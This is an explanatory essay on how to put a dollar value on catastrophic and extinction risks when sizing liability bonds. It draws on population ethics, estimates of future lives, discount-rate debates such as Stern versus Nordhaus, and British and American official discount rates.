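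### Why catastrophes cannot be priced one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes*, by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015), shows that adding the harm figures for separate threats can give a badly wrong total when the threats are large. A regulator could make this error by adding a figure for an engineered pandemic to one for a collapse of the power grid.

They start with catastrophes that destroy consumption, meaning what people use up out of their income. They measure each threat by the share of consumption, w, that people would give up permanently to remove it. If an extra dollar matters less the more one has, these shares do not add up. Under the assumption used earlier for the person with $3 million, that well-being is a constant minus 1/c, the combined share for several threats satisfies

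1 / (1 − w) − 1 = the sum of [1 / (1 − wᵢ) − 1],

where wᵢ is the share that people would give up to remove threat i alone while the others remain.

If removing each of ten threats is worth 10% of consumption, adding the values implies that people would give up everything they consume to remove all ten. The formula gives about 53% of consumption.

Now suppose that removing each threat costs 9% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because its benefit is 10%. Yet removing all ten threats would leave people worse off than removing none, and the best choice is to remove only two. Each project leaves people with less to spend, so paying for the next one hurts more. Each removal also makes the future more prosperous on average, which makes the remaining economic threats less worrying.

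Catastrophes that kill people may leave the survivors consuming as much as before. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2021) uses the value of a statistical life to convert deaths into an equally bad fall in consumption. The person with $3 million would pay about $136,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, so for them an event that kills one person in a hundred at random is as bad as losing 4.5% of lifetime consumption. An event that kills one in ten is as bad as losing nearly a third. If the dead were average workers, total output would fall by only about 1% in the first case and 10% in the second.

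Martin and Pindyck find that people should be willing to give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because of the risk of an economic contraction and not only because of the deaths. They also find that the risk of pandemics substantially raises the amount worth paying to reduce purely economic risks, so estimates for threats that kill nobody need to account for deadly ones too.

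When risks are very small, adding up their separate values closely approximates their combined value. Ten threats worth 0.1% of consumption each are together worth about 0.99% instead of 1%. A single company whose product adds a tiny risk therefore barely changes the arithmetic. But that tiny risk does more expected harm if the world already faces several large threats to income, because people who may become poor anyway would miss each lost dollar more. A regulator that sizes bonds for many companies would have to consider all the risks together.

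### Rich victims, poor victims and no survivors

Measuring harm by property gives most of the weight to people who own a lot of it. According to UBS, the 1.62 billion adults who each have less than $10,000 together own $3.2 trillion, or 0.6% of the wealth it counts. If they lost everything, the measured loss would be smaller than that from a 2% fall in US household wealth.

Adding up dollar losses makes sense if the bond is meant to pay for repairs, since a warehouse in Ohio costs more to rebuild than a hut in Malawi. If the bond is meant to make companies careful, its size should reflect how badly people are hurt. One way to do this is to give more weight to each dollar lost by a poorer person. For example, if the harm to well-being depends on the percentage of income lost, $1,000 taken from someone who earns $10,000 a year counts the same as $8,900 taken from someone who earns $89,000.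 But the weighted total would no longer measure the cost of repairs, and someone would have to choose the weights.

The method understates harm most when the people who die are poor. Suppose a disease killed 100 million people in countries that produce $1,000 per person a year. The world would lose $100 billion of output a year, or $500 billion over five years, a seventh of the loss in the Lloyd's cyberattack scenario. Output per survivor might rise, as English wages did after the Black Death, because fewer people would share the same land. At the OECD's value of about $1 million per life for low- and middle-income countries, the loss from the deaths would be about $100 trillion.

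The obvious way to include deaths is to add a separate value for them to the lost property and output, as Cutler and Summers did. This works if one avoids counting the dead person's own future consumption twice, since the value of a statistical life already includes it. But it gives up one of the main attractions of counting only output and wealth, which is that nobody has to put a price on a life.

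Extinction is the hardest case. Output would fall to zero, so the five-year loss would be $640 trillion at today's level of output, but that figure leaves out every later year. Counting all future output makes the answer depend mostly on the discount rate. A deeper problem is that lost output matters because people have to go without what it would have provided, and extinction would leave nobody to go without it.

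One reply is that someone has to size the bond beforehand, while people still have something to lose. Since extinction would cost them at least everything they own, the world's $600 trillion of wealth could serve as a minimum, though a very low one. For an activity with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, it gives an expected harm of $600 million, or about seven cents for each person alive. At the American value of a statistical life, the same risk comes to $14.20 per person.

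## Counting the generations that would have followed

Both the $14.20 and the seven cents leave out everyone who would have been born later. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that these people are the main reason extinction would be so bad. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and extinction. If only deaths matter, they are right. With 8.2 billion people alive, the war would kill about 8.1 billion, and killing the survivors would add 82 million. Parfit believed that losing the last 1% would be far worse than losing the other 99%. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Survivors of the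 war could rebuild and have descendants for most of that time, but extinction would prevent all of those lives.

He expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the lost happiness. Others, who care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress toward a just world, would object because the greatest achievements probably lie ahead. Only the utilitarian reason leads naturally to a dollar figure, since it gives every extra life a value that one can multiply by the number of lives. Future achievements seem hard to price.

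### Making people happy and making happy people

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives, so creating a person who has 50 happy years is as good as adding 50 happy years to an existing life. For his version of this view, Bostrom (2013) assumes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists.

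On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who hold such views think morality is about what happens to people, so they want to improve people's lives but see no similar reason to create more happy people. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years but never have children, and that human history then ends. On the strict person-affecting view, nothing bad has happened, because nobody is worse off. Parfit thought this was deeply mistaken, but not obviously so.

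Sudden extinction would still be terrible on a person-affecting view, since it would kill everyone alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only those people. When the world had 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left to live, they would have lost 247 billion years of life in an extinction. The estimate assumes that the risk of extinction over the century is 1% and that spending $1 billion a year would cut that risk by a hundredth. Each year of life saved then costs between $1,500 and $26,000. That compares well with health spending in rich countries, though not with the best global health programs.

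Person-affecting views can also produce enormous figures. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) points out that some people alive today might live long enough to share in the settlement of space, if medicine can stop aging. If a person's well-being keeps rising with the resources available, even a 1% chance of such a life could be worth an astronomical amount to them. They would also want the technology to arrive quickly, before they die of old age.

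Parfit's main argument against strict person-affecting views uses the example of a woman called Clare. If she conceives a child now, the child will have a good life but die at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. But the child who dies at 40 is not worse off, because that child would otherwise never have existed. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem. A cheap but polluting energy policy raises the same problem on a larger scale. Over the centuries, the policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the people eventually killed by the floods it causes would not have existed without it.

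Some philosophers accept that such choices make nothing worse. Many others take what Parfit calls a two-tier view, on which these effects matter, but less than harm to particular people. If an unborn person counted for a hundredth of a living one, 100 trillion future people would count as one trillion, still about 120 times the number now alive.

But Clare has one child either way. Her case shows at most that it is better for happier people to exist than less happy ones, and someone can accept that while denying that extra people make the world better. Parfit thought the question of how many people should exist was harder, and a dollar figure for extinction depends on the answer.

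### How many people could still live

In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) first considers the case in which humanity never leaves Earth. The United Nations expects about 11 billion people by 2100. Newberry assumes that the population stays at that level for a million years, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of how long humanity would last if it faced only natural dangers. That gives at least 100 trillion future lives. Bostrom (2013) assumes a smaller population of one billion that lasts for a billion years, which gives 10 quadrillion lives.

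Settling space raises the numbers much further. The Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so Newberry estimates that the solar system could support about 20 quintillion people at once. Over 2.5 billion years, that would add up to roughly 10²⁷ lives. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, supposes that a tenth of the reachable stars have a planet that could hold a billion people for a billion years. Newberry puts the resulting total at 10³⁵ lives, and uses Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies for an even larger scenario.

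The largest estimates assume that minds can run on computers. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that the resources around one star could supply 10⁴² operations a second. He used a high estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second to match a human brain, so the 10¹³ stars in our supercluster of galaxies could run 10³⁸ lives at a time. His later paper gives at least 10⁵² such lives over the whole future. These figures assume that computer minds would have experiences and that their lives would be good, and researchers disagree about both.

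| Estimate | Assumption | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry, Earth only | 11 billion people for a million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, Earth only | One billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Newberry, solar system | Population limited by the Sun's energy | 10²⁷ |
| *How big is the cosmic endowment* | A billion people at each of a tenth of the reachable stars | 10³⁵ |
| Bostrom, digital minds | Human-like minds running on computers | 10⁵² |

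Newberry weighs the scenarios by their probability and gets an average of about 10³⁰ lives. The estimate for an extreme skeptic, who gives humanity a one-in-10,000 chance of settling the solar system and no chance of going further, is still 10²⁸. The stated inputs don't seem to support that figure, because one ten-thousandth of the 10²⁷ lives in the solar-system scenario is 10²³, and the skeptic expects almost no digital minds. But even 10²³ is a billion times the Earth-only estimate, so a small chance of settling space still determines the average.

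Parfit considered a view on which extra people stop adding value once a period has enough of them. On this view, the figures for space would be much lower, because most of the extra people there live at the same time, but ten thousand more centuries on Earth would still be very valuable. He could not make the view work because, combined with his belief that extra suffering always matters, it implied that the same set of lives would be very good if spread over many centuries and very bad if all lived in one.

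At $50,000 per life, the value Posner used for extinction, the 100 trillion lives come to $5 quintillion, or about 39,000 years of world output. Bostrom's 10 quadrillion lives come to $500 quintillion, almost four million years of output. Darden School of Business' *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection* reports that economists' values per life run from $45,000 to $18.3 million, so $50,000 is close to the bottom of the range. Using the American value of $14.2 million would make each total 284 times as large. Moving from Earth to the solar system multiplies Newberry's total by ten trillion.

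None of these figures discounts lives for being far in the future, and discounting can shrink the figures enormously. Without it, a company that creates a one-in-a-million risk of extinction does $5 trillion of expected harm on Newberry's Earth-only estimate. If we count only people now alive, the expected harm is $116 billion, even at the American value per life.

### Matheny's asteroid calculation

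Calculations like these can easily justify spending more than the world economy produces. According to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), the journalist Bryan Walsh multiplied three quadrillion present and future people by $50,000 and got $150 quintillion. That total would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year to stop a cataclysmic asteroid. RealClearScience calls that annual sum preposterous because it is more than nine times the size of the world economy.

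The $750 trillion figure is so high partly because it includes the value of future lives and partly because the assumed risk is high. Dividing it by $150 quintillion gives an annual risk of one in 200,000. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, puts the chance of an extinction-level impact at about one in a million per century, or one in 100 million per year. At those odds, Walsh's method would justify $1.5 trillion a year, which is 500 times less but still implausibly high.

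Matheny counts years of life instead of whole lives. He supposes that humanity could last another 1.6 million years, as long as its relative *Homo erectus*, with a steady population of 10 billion. That gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ future years of life. A system for finding and deflecting asteroids might cost $20 billion and halve the risk for a century. On average it would therefore save

0.5 × (1 / 1,000,000) × 1.6 × 10¹⁶ = 8 billion years of life,

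at a cost of $2.50 each. American health programs often spend more than $100,000 to save one year of life. If humanity were certain to die out within a thousand years anyway, the cost would rise to $4,000, which is still cheap.

Matheny also makes a case that doesn't count distant generations. RealClearScience quotes him as saying that even if humanity were going to die out within a generation, ordinary values of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defense. That range can't rest on the same risk estimate, a one-in-100-million chance of extinction each year. With about 6.6 billion people alive in 2007, that risk amounts to an average of 66 deaths a year, and spending $16 billion to prevent them would come to over $240 million per life. The range presumably also covers smaller asteroids, which strike more often and would kill many people without ending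 humanity.

The case for his $20 billion system is weaker but still reasonable if only living people count. It would save about 3,300 of the people alive in 2007, for roughly $6 million each. That is less than the American value of a statistical life, but more than the $2.3 million based on average world income. So whether the system is worth buying for the living alone depends on which value one uses. It is clearly worth buying if one also counts even a thousand years of future people.

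### Later dangers shorten the future

An asteroid defense system that works this century does nothing about the next pandemic or war. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite as a critic of very large estimates, argues that continuing danger makes the expected future much shorter. In the simplest case, humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, in every century. The number of centuries it can expect to survive is then

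(1 − r) / r.

With 11 billion lives per century, the results are as follows:

| Risk per century | Expected centuries | Expected lives | Value at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 44 billion | $2.2 quadrillion |
| 1% | 99 | 1.1 trillion | $54 quadrillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 110 trillion | $5.5 quintillion |

Newberry's figure of 100 trillion lives therefore holds only if the risk is as low as about one in 10,000 per century. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, at about one in six over the next century. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity could expect about five more centuries and 55 billion more lives, nearly seven times the number of people now alive. At $50,000 each, those lives would add about $2.8 quadrillion to the harm figure, much less than the $19 quadrillion for living people valued at average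 world income.

Thorstad's model also implies that removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one century's worth of lives on average, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. When the risk is higher, there is more to remove, but the people saved face a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. Someone who thinks the world is very dangerous therefore has no more reason to pay for this century's safety than someone who thinks it is fairly safe.

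The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Ord and others think humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period that will end once it learns to control its most dangerous technologies. Even a small chance of this greatly raises the expected number of future lives. If the risk is 20% this century, a 1% chance that it then falls to one in a million per century adds about 90 trillion expected lives. Thorstad responds that the risk would have to fall very far and quite soon, and that there is little reason to expect this.

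The reply shows that a long future is possible, which is enough to make the average large. But the average then depends almost entirely on a guess at the chance that humanity will become nearly invulnerable. If that chance is 0.01% instead of 1%, the harm figure falls about a hundredfold, and no evidence available today could settle which number is right.

### Whether the population would recover

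Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would eventually repopulate the world. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh similarly distinguished recessions, floods and wars, from which people can recover, from risks that could permanently end humanity.

Alexandrie and Eden tested the assumption against three standard models of how many children people have. In the Malthusian model, land and other natural resources limit the population. A disaster leaves more resources for each survivor, so they have more children until the population recovers. In a second model, social norms determine family size. If half the people die and the rest keep having two children per couple, the population stays 50% lower for as long as the norms last.

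In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use to study modern birth rates, a disaster has two opposing effects on births. The survivors are richer and can afford more children, but their wages are also higher, so they give up more income when they spend time raising children. With the standard values that Alexandrie and Eden use, the second effect is stronger after any sudden loss of more than about 13% of the population, and the long-run percentage loss is then even larger than the initial one. If a war also destroyed factories and land in the same proportion as people, the survivors would be no richer than before, and the population would stay permanently smaller.

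If the population never recovers from a war that kills 99% of people, the war eliminates 99% of all future people, and extinction would eliminate only the remaining 1%. The war is then the bigger loss even on the total view, as most people expect.

Counting future generations also makes the harm from smaller accidents very large. In the social-norms model, the death of one typical person out of 8.2 billion lowers the future population by one part in 8.2 billion. On Newberry's Earth-only estimate, this prevents about 12,000 later lives, worth about $600 million at $50,000 each. A regulator who counted future generations when sizing a bond against extinction would have to explain why the harm from a fatal car crash should not also be valued at $600 million. Alexandrie and Eden reach a similar conclusion about charity. By their rough calculation, giving people mosquito nets and enough wealth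 to support the lives saved would create about a thousand times as many future lives per dollar as preventing engineered pandemics would, according to one prominent estimate for pandemic prevention. They warn against taking this literally.

They also give reasons why the Malthusian model might apply again. Families that want many children may pass on that preference until the population reaches natural limits, or AI may drive growth until energy or land runs short. Europe's population did recover from the Black Death, although its economy then depended far more on land. Birth rates in many countries are now too low to maintain the population, which suggests that recovery is not automatic. Still, it is much harder to believe that family norms will stay the same for a million years than that the population will recover at some point.

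### A debt with no creditor

Even if future people matter and someone has settled on their number, they could not collect compensation. Compensation is meant to bring people closer to the position they would have been in without the harm, and someone who is never conceived has no position to restore. Clare's case may show that a choice can be wrong without being worse for anyone, but it doesn't show that anyone is owed money.

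However, a stake can be forfeited without a victim. A defendant who misses a court date loses the bail money even if nobody was hurt. Living people could likewise demand a larger stake because they care about future generations. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) raises the possibility that people's present well-being already reflects what they expect the future to be worth. Wage studies would miss this, but a survey of what people would pay to prevent extinction might well include it. Adding a separate sum for future generations would then count some of the same loss twice.

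Extinction would also leave no state to collect the bond. Bostrom remarked in *Existential Risks* (2002) that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", because there would be no chance of getting paid. The threat of forfeiture would add little to a company's caution, since its owners would die with everyone else.

To have any effect, the money would have to be paid before extinction, for instance after a near miss. If near misses are a thousand times as likely as extinction and the harm figure is $5 quintillion, a stake matching the expected harm would be $5 quadrillion, more than eight times the world's wealth.

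The estimates for space also make the dollar figure depend on changes in risk too small for anyone to measure. At 10²⁷ lives and $50,000 each, a change in extinction risk of one in a billion billion is worth $50 trillion. A company could claim that its product makes the world very slightly safer, perhaps by helping scientists work a little faster, and that it deserves a $50 trillion credit instead of a charge. A rival could claim that the same product makes the world very slightly more dangerous.

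## How the discount rate changes the figure

Even a low discount rate makes space settlement negligible in the calculation. Newberry estimates 10²⁷ lives for the solar system over 2.5 billion years. If those lives begin 5,000 years from now at an even pace, a discount rate of 1% a year makes them count today as about a hundredth of one life in total, instead of in full as they would at a rate of zero.

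### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually build the discount rate from the Ramsey formula, which compares the value of a dollar of consumption now with that of a dollar next year.

Suppose people consume $50,000 each this year and their consumption grows by 2% a year. After 35 years it will have doubled to $100,000. An extra dollar will then do less good, because people will already have bought what they needed most. The number μ measures the strength of this effect. For someone who has become twice as rich, an extra dollar does half as much good if μ is 1 and a quarter as much if μ is 2. (The earlier assumption that well-being is a constant minus 1/c is the case in which μ is 2.)

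Let g now stand for the yearly growth of consumption. One year of growth divides the good that an extra dollar does by (1 + g)^μ. People may also care less about next year's well-being simply because it comes later. Economists call this pure time preference, and a rate of ρ divides the dollar's value by a further 1 + ρ. A dollar now is therefore worth 1 + r dollars next year, where

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^μ.

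For small percentages this is almost exactly

r = ρ + μg.

The British Treasury long set ρ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, which gives a discount rate of 2.5%. It then added 1 percentage point for the risk of catastrophe, bringing the rate to 3.5%, as Freeman and Groom explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026).

### Which reasons apply to lives

The Treasury's sum combines three reasons to discount: people are impatient, they expect to be richer later, and the future may never come.

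Greater wealth is a reason to discount money but not lives. Someone in 2200 may be ten times as rich as people are today, so an extra dollar would do them little good, but they would lose as much by dying as someone would today. The Treasury therefore discounted health at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, leaving out the 2% for growth. Freeman and Groom would instead convert health into money year by year and then discount it at the full 3.5%. If the money value of health rises by 2% a year, the result is nearly the same, because 3.5% minus 2% is 1.5%.

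An analyst who keeps the value of a statistical life at today's $14.2 million while discounting at 3.5% assumes that people will grow richer without becoming willing to pay more for safety. If that value should rise by 2% a year, holding it constant makes a death a century from now count for about a seventh of what it should.

Future lives, like future money, can be discounted for the chance that they never come about. Spread evenly over a century, Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe is about 0.18% a year. If that risk continued, a life due to begin in 1,000 years would count for about a sixth of a present one. But Thorstad's calculation of expected future lives already allows for later extinctions, so anyone who starts from his totals should not discount for the same risk again.

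Whether the discount rate should include impatience is harder to settle. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Matthew Taylor observes that people generally prefer good experiences sooner. His colleague Hayden Holmes replies that people can't save or trade health like money, and that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health later in life. Both describe choices people make about their own lives, but a government that applies impatience across generations gives some people less weight because they were born later. Ramsey called that kind of discounting "ethically indefensible".

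Over long periods the effect is extreme. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh says that a 5% rate makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. The sum is right, since 1.05 multiplied by itself 500 times is about 39 billion. Lower rates give less absurd results:

| Discount rate | Lives in 500 years that equal one life today |
|---|---|
| 1% | 145 |
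| 2% | 20,000 |
| 3% | 2.6 million |
| 5% | 39 billion |

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and Parfit argue that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. They think the usual arguments for discounting well-being support other conclusions. If predictions about the distant future are unreliable, people should adjust the probabilities. If caring equally about everyone in the future would require enormous sacrifices, people can say that morality limits how much they must sacrifice, without pretending that later deaths are less bad. People may also favor their own children over distant descendants, but that does not entitle them to inflict grave harm on those descendants. This last reply matters for a bond because a bond covers harm that a company causes, not help that it fails to give.

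In 1983, Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin raised a practical objection to a zero discount rate for lives. If an agency discounts its costs but not the lives it saves, almost any program looks better when it starts a year later, because the money can earn interest in the meantime. The agency would then postpone such programs forever. This is a problem for a vaccination campaign that could save as many people next year as this year. The objection is weaker for programs meant to prevent extinction, because humanity could go extinct during the delay, and the interest earned could not reverse that.

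### All future output as one sum

The five-year GDP loss from an extinction leaves out every later year. Discounting makes it possible to add those years. Let Y be next year's world output, growing at g from then on. Its present value is

Y / (1 + r) + Y(1 + g) / (1 + r)² + Y(1 + g)² / (1 + r)³ + …

Each term is (1 + g) / (1 + r) times the one before it. If r is larger than g, the terms shrink and the whole series adds up to

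Y / (r − g).

The result depends on the gap between the two rates. With world output of $120 trillion, it comes to:

| Gap between r and g | Present value of all future output | Share from the first 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $4 quadrillion | 95% |
| 1% | $12 quadrillion | 63% |
| 0.1% | $120 quadrillion | about 10% |

If a company creates a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, these figures imply an expected harm of $4 billion, $12 billion or $120 billion. The $4 billion covers little beyond the lifetimes of people now alive and their children. The $120 billion is close to the $116 billion from valuing only living people at the American value of a statistical life, but this is a coincidence because the two calculations count different things.

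If r is equal to g, each future year adds another $120 trillion and the sum has no limit. If r is below g, each year adds more than the last. An infinite harm figure would be useless for setting a bond, because any risk above zero would require an infinite stake. It also relies on growth that cannot happen. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁶, roughly a million times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth must slow at some point, but the formula cannot be used to predict when.

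A constant stream of lives works in the same way, with no growth to subtract. Suppose 110 million people are born each year, which gives the 11 billion lives per century used earlier. Dividing 110 million by the discount rate on lives gives their present number:

| Discount rate on lives | Future lives, as present lives | Value at $50,000 each | Value at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.7 billion | $183 trillion | $52 quadrillion |
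| 1% | 11 billion | $550 trillion | $156 quadrillion |
| 0.1% | 110 billion | $5.5 quadrillion | $1.6 quintillion |
| 0.01% | 1.1 trillion | $55 quadrillion | $16 quintillion |

At a 3% discount rate, all future generations count for less than half as much as the 8.2 billion people now alive. Someone who accepts Parfit's view of extinction but uses that rate would therefore raise the harm figure by less than half. At 0.01%, future generations count for more than 130 times as much as the living, and at zero the total depends only on how long humanity lasts.

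### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over the rate concerned climate change, which also imposes most of its costs on later generations. In *The Economics of Climate Change* (2006), a review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern refused to give people's welfare less weight just because they would live later. He set ρ at 0.1% a year, solely to account for the chance that humanity would die out. With μ at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%.

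William Nordhaus replied that the rate should match the actual returns on saving and investment. His climate model at the time used a ρ of 1.5% and a μ of 2, which with 2% growth gives a discount rate of 5.5%. He argued that if ordinary investments earn that much, future generations would be better off inheriting more capital than a climate project that earns 1.4%.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
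| Discount rate, r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Growth, g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Present value of $1 million due in a century | $249,000 | $4,700 |
| Present value of all future output | $120 quadrillion | $3.4 quadrillion |

The two economists' rates give totals that differ by a factor of 35, though neither chose his rate to price extinction. With Stern's μ of 1, growth cancels out and r − g equals ρ. His $120 quadrillion therefore depends almost entirely on the 0.1% he allowed for extinction, which was a rough judgment. If he had chosen 0.2%, close to the yearly risk that Ord's estimate implies, the total would have been half as large.

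Nordhaus's argument is strong where money can make up for the damage. A richer generation can build sea walls, and it may prefer a large investment fund to slightly lower seas. But a fund cannot compensate people for extinction, so the return on investment is a poor guide to how much their survival is worth. The return is still relevant to the cost of tying up money in a stake.

### Rates for the distant future

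Nobody knows what the right rate will be in 300 years. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty lowers the rate to use. Suppose the correct rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% forever. A payment of $1 million due in a century is worth about $370,000 today at 1% and $1,150 at 7%, an average of about $185,000. A single rate of 1.7% gives the same value, well below the 4% midpoint of the two rates. For a payment due in 500 years, the equivalent rate falls to 1.1%. Over such long periods, the average depends almost entirely on the 1% case.

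Christian Gollier objected that averaging what an investment grows into, instead of what a future payment is worth today, makes the discount rate rise toward the highest possibility. He and Weitzman later reconciled the two results in a joint paper, which showed that lasting uncertainty about the rate does make it decline once the calculation includes how much people value a dollar in rich and poor futures.

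Freeman and Groom studied British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs in growth barely lower the long-run discount rate. The rate falls substantially only if the economy might enter a long period of slower growth. Allowing for that possibility lowers the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century, and little more after that.

House prices offer rare evidence on how people value benefits more than a century away. In Britain and Singapore, a buyer can own a home permanently or buy a lease of 99 to 999 years. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel compared the prices of otherwise similar homes. A lease with 100 years left sold for at least 10% less than permanent ownership. The difference is what buyers pay today for the use of the home after the lease ends, and it implies a discount rate below 2.6%.

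If rents grow at a rate g and the discount rate is r, the share of a home's value that comes from rents after the first 100 years is about ((1 + g) / (1 + r))¹⁰⁰. A share of 10% to 15% implies that r is roughly 2 percentage points higher than g. With the same gap between the discount rate and the growth rate of world output, all future world output would be worth about $6 quadrillion today.

These buyers were spending their own money, so their choices are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. But most of them expected to sell or bequeath the home long before the lease ended, so the prices reflect what they thought later buyers would pay. The prices also measure the value of rent, so paying a little more for a permanent home doesn't show whether a family thinks deaths in the year 2200 matter less than deaths today.

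Experts disagree less than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus might suggest. Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed about 200 of them for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommended rate for safe long-term projects was 2%, and more than three-quarters of respondents found that rate acceptable. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, although the average was 1.1%.

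Even this agreement leaves the value of all future output uncertain, because the formula depends on the small difference between r and g. The median answers, 2% for the discount rate and 1.6% for growth, give a value of $30 quadrillion. The average answers, 2.27% and 1.7%, give $21 quadrillion. The survey also asked about safe projects, but future output is risky. Freeman and Groom recommend adding one percentage point to the discount rate for the risk of an average public project, which lowers the $30 quadrillion figure to less than $9 quadrillion.

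### Official rates in the United States and Britain

American policy has recently moved back to higher rates. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced the 3% and 7% rates used in regulatory analysis with a single rate of 2%, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. According to Bergeson and Hutton, that rate would have fallen to 1.1% over the long term. President Trump revoked the change in 2025 and restored the 2003 rules. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a guide to Trump's order, states that agencies must again use both 3% and 7% in cost-benefit analysis.

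A separate circular, A-94, covers federal spending programs. In April 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought withdrew its 2023 version and reinstated the 1992 version (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). Under the 1992 version, the standard discount rate is 7%; before that version, it was 10% (Cordes, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

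The budget office also publishes much lower rates based on government borrowing costs. After inflation, they range from 1.1% for three years to 2.0% for 30 years in Vought's *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (2026). Agencies may use these rates for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, but not for regulation or for judging whether a public investment is worthwhile. A regulator sizing a bond therefore could not simply adopt the 2% rate.

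Britain has moved in the opposite direction. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the manual for judging public projects, used 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% after that, with a limit of 125 years. In June 2026 Freeman and Groom recommended a lower growth estimate of 1.5%, a μ of 1.25, and a new deduction of 0.5% for the possibility of rare economic disasters. Together with the unchanged 0.5% for impatience, these give

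0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidelines. They then added one percentage point because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well, which makes their benefits less valuable. The Treasury adopted the resulting 3% in the October 2026 budget. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026).

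The review also recommended a lower rate, starting at 1.5%, for projects that protect society from severe disasters, such as pandemic preparedness. These projects bring little benefit in most years but a great deal when people are poorest and need help most. The same reasoning supports a low rate for the economic damage from a catastrophe that leaves survivors. It does not apply to extinction, because there would be no impoverished survivors.

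The choice of rule greatly changes the present value of the same loss:

| Rule | Present value of a $1 million loss in a century |
|---|---|
| United States, 7% | $1,150 |
| United States, 3% | $52,000 |
| Britain before the 2026 change | $51,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects | $78,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, protection against disasters | $339,000 |

Freeman and Groom recommend against a standard discount rate beyond 125 years, because tiny changes in assumptions would then dominate the result. They suggest that officials analyze the effects on well-being directly instead. Yet if the discount rate (r) exceeds the growth rate (g) by 0.1 percentage points, nearly nine-tenths of the value of future output lies beyond year 125.

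### Halving the risk for a century

Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025) apply these ideas to extinction in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*. They estimate what the world would gain by halving the risk of human-caused extinction between 2026 and 2125, with the risk then returning to its old level. They assume a constant yearly risk, a steady population of about 8.4 billion, and a limit of 1.6 million years on humanity's future. They value each year of life at world output per person, and their main calculation uses a discount rate of zero.

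The calculation uses a range of risks from published guesses by scientists and philosophers. The lowest works out at about a 7% chance of extinction in a century and the highest at about 77%. Across this range, halving the risk adds between 35 and 49 years to humanity's expected future, or 296 billion to 412 billion years of life.

For small risks, the gain is close to 50 years, half the 100 years that Thorstad's model gives for removing the risk entirely. When the risk is high, the gain is smaller because humanity may still die out before the century ends, even at the lower risk.

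The paper gives two conflicting dollar ranges for this gain, $1.3 quadrillion to $1.8 quadrillion in one passage and $3.6 quadrillion to $5 quadrillion in another. The higher range is more plausible because dividing it by the years gained implies world output of about $102 trillion a year, while the lower range implies only $37 trillion.

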